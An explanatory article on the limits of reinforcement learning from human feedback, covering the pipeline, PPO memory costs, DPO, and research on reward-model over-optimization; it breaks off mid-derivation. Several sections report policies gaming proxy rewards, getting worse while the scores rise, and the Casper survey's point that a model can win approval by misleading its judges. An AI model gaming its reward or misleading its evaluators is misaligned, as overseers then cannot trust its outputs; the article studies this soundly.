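# Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Complexity, Single Rewards and Human Annotation

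## How human comparisons become a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each. A second model is fitted to their choices and learns to score outputs as those people would. The original system is then trained to produce outputs that score well. Early work applied the method to video games and simulated robotics. It became famous in 2022, when OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and the developers of Claude, Llama and many other language models have used it since.

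Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, generates George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through RLHF and other later training, generates Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Practitioners call all the training after pretraining "post-training".

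### Why ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learner has done. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want from a machine have no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. An engineer could write a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but the robot would probably learn to satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg well. People can demonstrate a task instead, but only if they can perform the behaviour themselves, which they can't if the robot's body is nothing like a human one. They can still recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is all they need to compare two attempts.

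*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that with text, too, it is usually easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer from scratch. Politeness, tone and creativity also have no single correct answer to write down for a model to copy.

Reinforcement learning takes too many trials to pay people to judge them all. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict human choices and used its predictions as the reward. Their contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds. They judged less than 1% of what the learning system did. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks the team tried. About an hour was enough to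 teach a backflip, for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Annotators (people paid to compare, rate or write answers for training) preferred the resulting model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Holding length constant lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points, which left most of the gain intact.

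### The three stages

InstructGPT applied the recipe to instructions of every kind, and its three stages became the standard pipeline.

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to sample prompts, and the pretrained model trains on them with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. It learns the question-and-answer format and some of the desired style. However, Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate every example in the set, including the poor ones.

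Next comes the reward model. The fine-tuned model produces two or more answers to each prompt, and annotators say which they prefer. To turn choices into scores, the pipeline relies on an assumption from 1952 known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first to the second. Each answer's score, $r(x,y)$, is a single number. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal. With a gap of 1, it predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two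 players' points giving the odds of a win.

The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and developers have to fix the zero point by convention. As the gap widens, the predicted probability approaches certainty, but people make mistakes even on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps any prediction at 95%. The formula also has no term for the person who chose, so, as Liu and colleagues note, it treats all annotators as sharing one underlying preference mechanism.

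The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a scalar reward. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log(1+e^{-g})\big],\qquad g=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ is the set of collected comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the comparisons. The quantity in brackets is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss on that comparison is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31. Training reduces the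 average loss by raising the scores of chosen answers and lowering those of rejected ones until the gaps between scores match the frequencies of people's choices as closely as the network allows.

In the last stage the language model trains against these scores. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the thing being trained, the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy should raise its average score, but with a restraint:

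$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ gives to prompts $x$ from a training set. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the prompts and the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away.

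Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the policy as it moves away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model was trained, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable. They also showed that a weak penalty leads to over-optimization, which means raising the score past the point where real quality stops improving. As they optimized harder against an early reward model, the summaries at first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to what annotators preferred.

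The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state and build on:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy gives each answer a probability equal to its old probability times a factor that grows with the reward, divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all answers, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

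For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the reference policy and rewards of 0 and 1, and let $\beta$ be 0.5. The first answer keeps its weight of 0.8, because $e^{0}=1$, and the second gets $0.2\times e^{2}$, about 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65, so the policy still gives the worse answer about a third of the time. Always giving the better answer would earn more reward but also a larger penalty. That policy scores about 0.20 on the full objective, the same as the reference policy, while the optimal policy scores 0.41. If $\beta$ were 5, the probability of the better answer would rise only to 0.23, and if $\beta$ were 0.1, it would rise to almost 1.

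Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because it requires summing over every answer the model could write. The original pipeline instead approaches the optimum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and shifts the policy in small steps.

### Fresh answers and stored ones

On-policy answers come from the current policy, while offline answers come from a fixed set collected beforehand. Because the policy changes as it trains, a reward model fitted to comparisons between earlier answers may have to score new answers that resemble none of them.

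The reinforcement learning stage is on-policy because PPO trains on newly sampled answers, but the human comparisons need not come from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the system's latest behaviour throughout training, and found that this improved performance and prevented the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent annotators large batches and retrained between batches, to control label quality more tightly. OpenAI's InstructGPT team drew most of its comparisons from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and a minority from models already trained with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) can work entirely offline, training the policy on a stored set of comparisons with no separate reward model and no new sampling during training.

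### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that made the pipeline standard. The team hired only about 40 contractors, through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates agreed with the researchers. Most of the prompts for the later stages came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

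| Stage | Training prompts | Written by annotators | From customers | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking produced more comparisons from each sitting. Four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. These pairs are far from independent. When the team shuffled them together as separate evidence, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples at the expense of new cases) after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training fixed this. These results also suggest that the amount of distinct human judgment in the set is closer to the 33,000 rankings than to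 the hundreds of thousands of pairs.

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered the model's scores on several public language benchmarks. The team therefore added some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to the objective, which reversed most of the decline.

Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

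The same annotators supplied the training data and judged the outcome, so the model might merely have learned the tastes of 40 people. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group who had produced no training data, and these annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is only partly reassuring, because the second group came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model reflects its annotators, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and OpenAI's customers, none of whom represent users at large.

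### Where RLHF sits now

In early 2023, RLHF was nearly synonymous with post-training. Lambert now describes it as one of three components, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last of these bases the reward on an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known correct answer. Lambert writes that most of the innovation has moved to verifiable rewards, while RLHF is used for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

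Some developers skip RLHF. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only verifiable rewards because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set, which removed the need for a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. Others keep RLHF for tasks that no program can check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with mathematics and code and leaves RLHF until last. The developers thought a preference reward on open-ended writing was the reward a policy was most likely to game, so they introduced it late to shorten the exposure. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark that reports how often a model's answers win against a rival's, the RLHF stage raised the score on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0% and the score on the other set of prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. The recipe used no newly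 commissioned human annotation at any stage.

### Three criticisms

One of critics' three main complaints about this pipeline is its complexity. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", with several large models to train and a sampling loop to keep under control. Everyone agrees that the pipeline has many parts. The questions to test are whether those parts are fragile enough to damage the finished model, or whether a simpler method would do as well.

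Another criticism is that a single number can't capture everything that matters about an answer. An answer can be accurate and rude, or safe and useless, and the reward model must still give it one score. That score must also represent everyone, although Ouyang and colleagues say that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once. If the critics are right, even a flawless reward model and optimizer would serve some purposes or some people badly.

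The remaining complaint is about the annotators, who tire, disagree with one another, sometimes lack the knowledge to judge what they are reading, and cost money. To save money, most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labelled by only one contractor each, which makes it hard to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most annotators share.

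In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the known problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would take a method other than RLHF to overcome. The tractable problems include careless mistakes by annotators and the choice of an unrepresentative group of annotators. The fundamental ones include people's inability to evaluate very difficult work, a model's ability to win approval by misleading the person who judges it, and the trade-off between the cost of feedback and its quality, which is unavoidable because budgets are finite.

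Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They classify careless mistakes as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, even though nobody will ever eliminate them entirely. The line also depends on the definition of RLHF. Amazon's recipe includes a stage called RLHF, but Amazon paid for no new human feedback. Someone who regards this as RLHF will find the cost of annotation much more tractable than someone who regards it as a replacement for RLHF.

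## What makes the pipeline complex

People who call RLHF complex may mean any of four things. The pipeline has several stages, each with its own data and training run. The reinforcement learning stage keeps several large models in memory at once. Small choices in the code can determine whether training works. Errors also pass from one stage to the next, because the reward model learns the annotators' mistakes and the policy then trains on the reward model's mistakes. These problems have different remedies. For instance, more hardware solves the memory problem but doesn't fix a reward model that gives high scores to bad answers.

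### One PPO update

A single PPO update shows why the reinforcement learning stage needs so many parts. Given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the policy might write an answer of three tokens: "Canberra", a full stop, and an end-of-text marker. A real update covers hundreds or thousands of answers, but the steps are the same.

The reward model scores the finished answer, say at 2.0. The software then subtracts a KL penalty for each token, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that token and the reference policy's. If the logarithms are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01. The last penalty is negative, and so slightly raises the reward, because the policy gave that token less probability than the reference policy did. The answer's total reward is 1.94. In this scheme, which *Back to Basics*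 (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail, the software adds the reward model's score only at the end marker, and the other tokens receive only their KL penalties.

A reward of 1.94 is good only if the policy usually earns less on this prompt. PPO therefore uses another network, the value model (or critic), to predict the remaining reward at each point in the answer. The advantage is the actual remaining reward minus the predicted one. If the value model predicts 1.5 before the answer starts, "Canberra" has an advantage of 0.44. If it predicts 1.9 after "Canberra", when the remaining reward is 1.99, the full stop has an advantage of only 0.09. Most of the credit therefore goes to "Canberra", the token that made the answer right.

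Now the policy takes its step. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, by maximizing this quantity for each token:

$$\min\Big(f_t\,A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(f_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big),\qquad f_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of token $y_t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the recent version that generated the answers. The clip function keeps the ratio $f_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and "Canberra" had a probability of 0.30 under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, raising it beyond 0.36 in this update does not increase the objective. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, whereas the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from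 its starting point over the whole run.

### Four models in memory

The update involves four models. Two of them are in training, and training takes far more memory than use. In a common setup, a model that only runs needs 2 bytes for each parameter. A model in training needs about 16, because the optimizer also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. For models of 7 billion parameters each, that works out as follows:

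| Model | Job in the update | In training? | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers and takes the step | Yes | 112 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes | 112 GB |
| Reference policy | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No | 14 GB |

RLHF needs a total of 252 GB of GPU memory, compared with 112 GB for supervised fine-tuning of the same policy. These figures exclude the working memory for long texts. An H100, a standard GPU for this work, has 80 GB.

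These computing demands have shaped researchers' experiments. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used machines with eight H100s but still moved the reference policy and the reward model out of GPU memory when running PPO on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) reports no experiments that update all of the policy's weights with PPO, citing the "extreme cost", and instead trains small matrices added to the model.

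The pipeline also requires substantial compute. The policy runs a pass through its network for every token it writes, while each of the other models can process a finished answer in one pass. The policy and the value model then need further passes to compute their weight updates. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for models that handle images as well as text, attributes the heavy demand to training these two models at the same time and identifies this as the main reason researchers looked for simpler algorithms.

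### Details that decide whether training works

PPO had a reputation for fragility before anyone used it to train chatbots. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared it with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization. PPO earned more reward, but most of the gain came from "code-level optimizations", adjustments that appear only in the code or that papers mention as side details. Someone who implemented PPO from its main equations could easily have missed most of that gain.

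Language models added more such details. Huang and colleagues published the first open reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' finding that summarization results improved with model size, and listed more than 20 details that mattered. One concerns dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. PPO's ratio $f_t$ then differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty also becomes unreliable.

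To process answers of different lengths together, software fills up the short ones with a padding token, and many programmers use the end-of-text marker as that token. Training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end marker, and the trained model often fails to stop when its answer is complete.

The software must also read the reward at the right token. The reward model produces a score at every token, but only the score at the end marker is meant to be used. In an example from Huang and colleagues, that score is 0.65, while the scores at the first six tokens lie between −4.47 and −7.04. A program that read the score two tokens too early would get −1.83 and train the policy badly without producing an error message.

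Writing the details down removed much of the difficulty. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all three stages, without searching for better settings, and ran each experiment with four random seeds. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. The first six details on their list concern data preparation, including the padding problem and the right way to shorten a long post, and would cause trouble even for a developer who used no reinforcement learning.

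### Dropping the value model

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO's safeguards against bad updates do little for language models. Researchers designed PPO for learners that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin a training run. A language model starts from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at each point in a text it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. The team argued that updates are much gentler in this setting.

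They tested this by varying $\lambda$, a setting that controls how much PPO relies on the value model. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage uses the reward the answer actually received, as in the Canberra example. At $\lambda=0$, the value model's next prediction replaces the rest of the reward, and "Canberra" would have an advantage of −0.05 + 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.35. Predictions vary less than actual rewards, but any error in them directly affects the policy. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they tried four values of $\lambda$, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. Turning off the clip made no meaningful difference, which is unsurprising because it had been active less than 5% of the time.

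In the full comparison, the most basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. The comparison used summarization and chat tasks on models that are small by current standards, but it covered many of the settings in which PPO had become the default.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method the team recommended, replaces the value model with arithmetic. The policy writes $k$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

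$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are about −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so in the Canberra example the full stop would get as much credit as the city's name. Ahmadian and colleagues found that this loss of detail did no harm.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, works similarly. It subtracts the whole group's average from each reward and, in its original form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the same four rewards, this gives about −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39.

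Simpler algorithms also have delicate details. Dividing by the standard deviation, for example, can amplify noise. Chang and colleagues, who built Amazon's Rufus-Air, calculate the effect for groups of 16 answers. If one answer scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of 3.75. If it beats the rest by only 0.1, its advantage is still 3.75, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. The team trained a web-search agent on scores from a language-model judge that did not always grade the same answer alike, so small gaps often meant nothing. The agent trained without the division did better at every matched evaluation than the one trained with it.

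Dropping the value model cuts the memory total in the table from 252 GB to 140 GB. The policy, the reference policy and the reward model all stay, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) notes. The policy must also generate several answers to each prompt, which takes time. GRPO can do without a learned reward model only when something else, such as an automatic check, supplies the reward, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as needing none. Amazon's RLHF stage combines GRPO with a learned reward model.

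### Over-optimization

An optimizer that needs fewer resources still trains the policy on the reward model's mistakes. To measure the effect of those mistakes, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many answers, and collecting that many human judgments costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as better. The team used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

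They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

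The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means faster initial improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it at $n=60{,}000$.

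Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes the team tried, peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not over-optimize sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers long after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with equal variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects equally for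 quality and noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings an average of half a point of real improvement, and the gold score still rises.

The experiment's main weakness is that its gold model is itself a reward model. The gold model and the proxies may share errors that a person would notice, and the gold model's labels contain none of the mistakes annotators make. The results therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

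### How much data buys how much optimization

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model answers as having normally distributed true quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove a ceiling on the average improvement $\Delta$ that any policy can achieve:

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

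Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $p$ represents how much comparisons on one prompt help with another. They also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the upper bound.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When $K$ is small, the policy stops short of what the comparisons could support, but once $K$ is large, moving the policy further brings no gain and may lead to over-optimization. The permitted divergence should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In this simplified model, doubling the achievable improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with 10,000 would need about $10^{16}$.

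The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line. The evidence is therefore much stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

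This confirms Gao and colleagues' basic finding on newer and larger models, and adds the missing account of data. It does not show that the finding holds for human judgments, because a reward model again scored the answers. The team also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training policies, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning but leaves out the instabilities of an actual run.

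### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty is the standard defence against over-optimization, but the evidence for it is weaker than its widespread use suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

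Early stopping uses less memory because it needs no reference policy, but developers have to know when to stop. They can't tell from the proxy score, which is still rising when real quality starts to fall, so they need a separate measure, such as fresh human judgments or benchmarks not used in training.

Recent projects differ on whether to use the KL penalty. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, left it out of Mellum 2, and Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) say in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that recent large open projects have converged on the same choice. Yet Chang and colleagues kept a very small penalty when they trained their web-search agent. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible tokens, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty but only to 0.94 with it. So the penalty can steady a run even if it doesn't improve the trade-off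 that Gao and colleagues measured.

Another defence is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree, for example by using the lowest score as the reward. This helps with mistakes that only some of the models make. But reward models that start from similar language models and learn from the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, and an ensemble can't detect those. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of a 2023 study, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also add models to a pipeline that critics think already has too many. Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers addresses the cause more directly, but it requires more human labelling.

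### Rufus-Air and its eight stages

Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, shows how a current pipeline deals with these problems. Its training starts with supervised fine-tuning, moves through reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding as an agent and web search, and ends with RLHF. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced.

The developers ordered the stages from the hardest reward for a policy to game to the easiest, so RLHF comes last. The instruction-following stage comes early even though its reward comes from a language model judge rather than an automatic check, because the policy could already do most of what the judge was checking and had little to gain from tricking it. Chang and colleagues say that this order worked but that they have not shown it to be the best.

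Because every training stage changes the same weights, problems in RLHF, the last stage, can damage unrelated abilities the model learned earlier. Chang and colleagues saw this when they were choosing prompts. They tried HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from Anthropic that contained empty and broken examples, and training on its unfiltered prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions. They also tried HelpSteer3, which has more varied and complicated tasks. The reward model could not score answers to it reliably, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning declined. Prompts with many precise constraints failed for a similar reason.

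The version that Amazon kept uses 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. It also lowers the scores of overlong answers, because earlier stages had made the model wordier without making it more useful. This stage produced the gains on Arena-Hard v2 already described and did little damage this time, as the other benchmarks that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

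The larger of those gains, in creative writing, brings Rufus-Air to 53.0% after RLHF. Z.ai, the company that made the base model, also released its own finished version, which scores 60.3%. The judge on this benchmark is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the figures don't directly measure how human readers would rate the writing.

### Complex or needlessly complex

InstructGPT had three stages in 2022 and Rufus-Air has eight, but RLHF accounts for none of the increase. The six stages between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF teach reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, with rewards from programs or language-model judges. RLHF takes one training stage in Rufus-Air, down from two in InstructGPT, because Amazon downloaded a reward model that others had trained. RLHF is also not the main expense. Chang and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, which took 64 machines of eight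 GPUs each about 13 days, the largest single cost they can account for. Maintaining the service that lets the coding agent run its programs safely costs around $10,000 a month.

Mellum 2's developers avoided RLHF and the noise of a learned reward model, although the grading system that Kojic and colleagues describe still uses a language model to grade free-form answers. Each version of Mellum 2 goes through only two stages after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

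The reinforcement learning stage is still complex. Separate machines generate the answers and train the policy, and other services grade the results. Mellum 2 sends each token through 8 of 64 specialized subnetworks, and the generation software sometimes selects different subnetworks from the training software. The two programs then compute different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. To keep a few such tokens from dominating an update, the team discards any token where one probability is less than half or more than five times the other.

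The Mellum 2 team also kept PPO's clip, which Ahmadian and colleagues had found rarely took effect. Part of the reason may be that Mellum 2 trains on answers up to two updates old. The clip was designed for cases where the policy has changed since it generated its answers, so a component that one pipeline doesn't need may be useful in another.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports similar trouble in smaller projects that also used verifiable rewards. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. Developers who drop the learned reward model avoid its errors, but they still face the difficulties of reinforcement learning and the risk that a policy will earn its reward without doing what they intended.

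A fair way to test whether a part of the pipeline is needed is to remove it and see what gets worse. Ahmadian and colleagues' evidence suggests that the value model is unnecessary, and neither Amazon's RLHF stage nor Mellum 2 uses one. But *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a wide consensus that models trained only with supervised fine-tuning perform worse than those that also go through reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

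Whether the pipeline needs a reward model depends on the task. During an early training run of the version of Mellum 2 meant to answer briefly, the policy began to think aloud in its answers, with strings of "wait" and "let me check". The answers could still be correct, so the automatic checks did not penalize them. Kojic and colleagues listed such expressions and lowered the reward for correct answers that contained many of them, which reduced the average number per mathematics answer from 7.3 to 0.6. This worked because the fault could be recognized by particular words. It would be much harder to write a word list for answers that are dull, condescending or beside the point.

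## Whether the reward model and reinforcement learning can be left out

Even without a value model, RLHF requires fitting a reward model and then generating new answers from the policy throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both steps and trains the policy with a loss very similar to the one normally used to fit the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the mathematics of RLHF and presented DPO as a simpler way to reach the same optimum.

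### The derivation

The starting point is again the exact solution of RLHF's penalised objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

RLHF uses this relationship in one direction: given a reward, find the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a particular policy would be the best one:

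$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any answer a developer feeds it. The second term contains $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the DPO loss:

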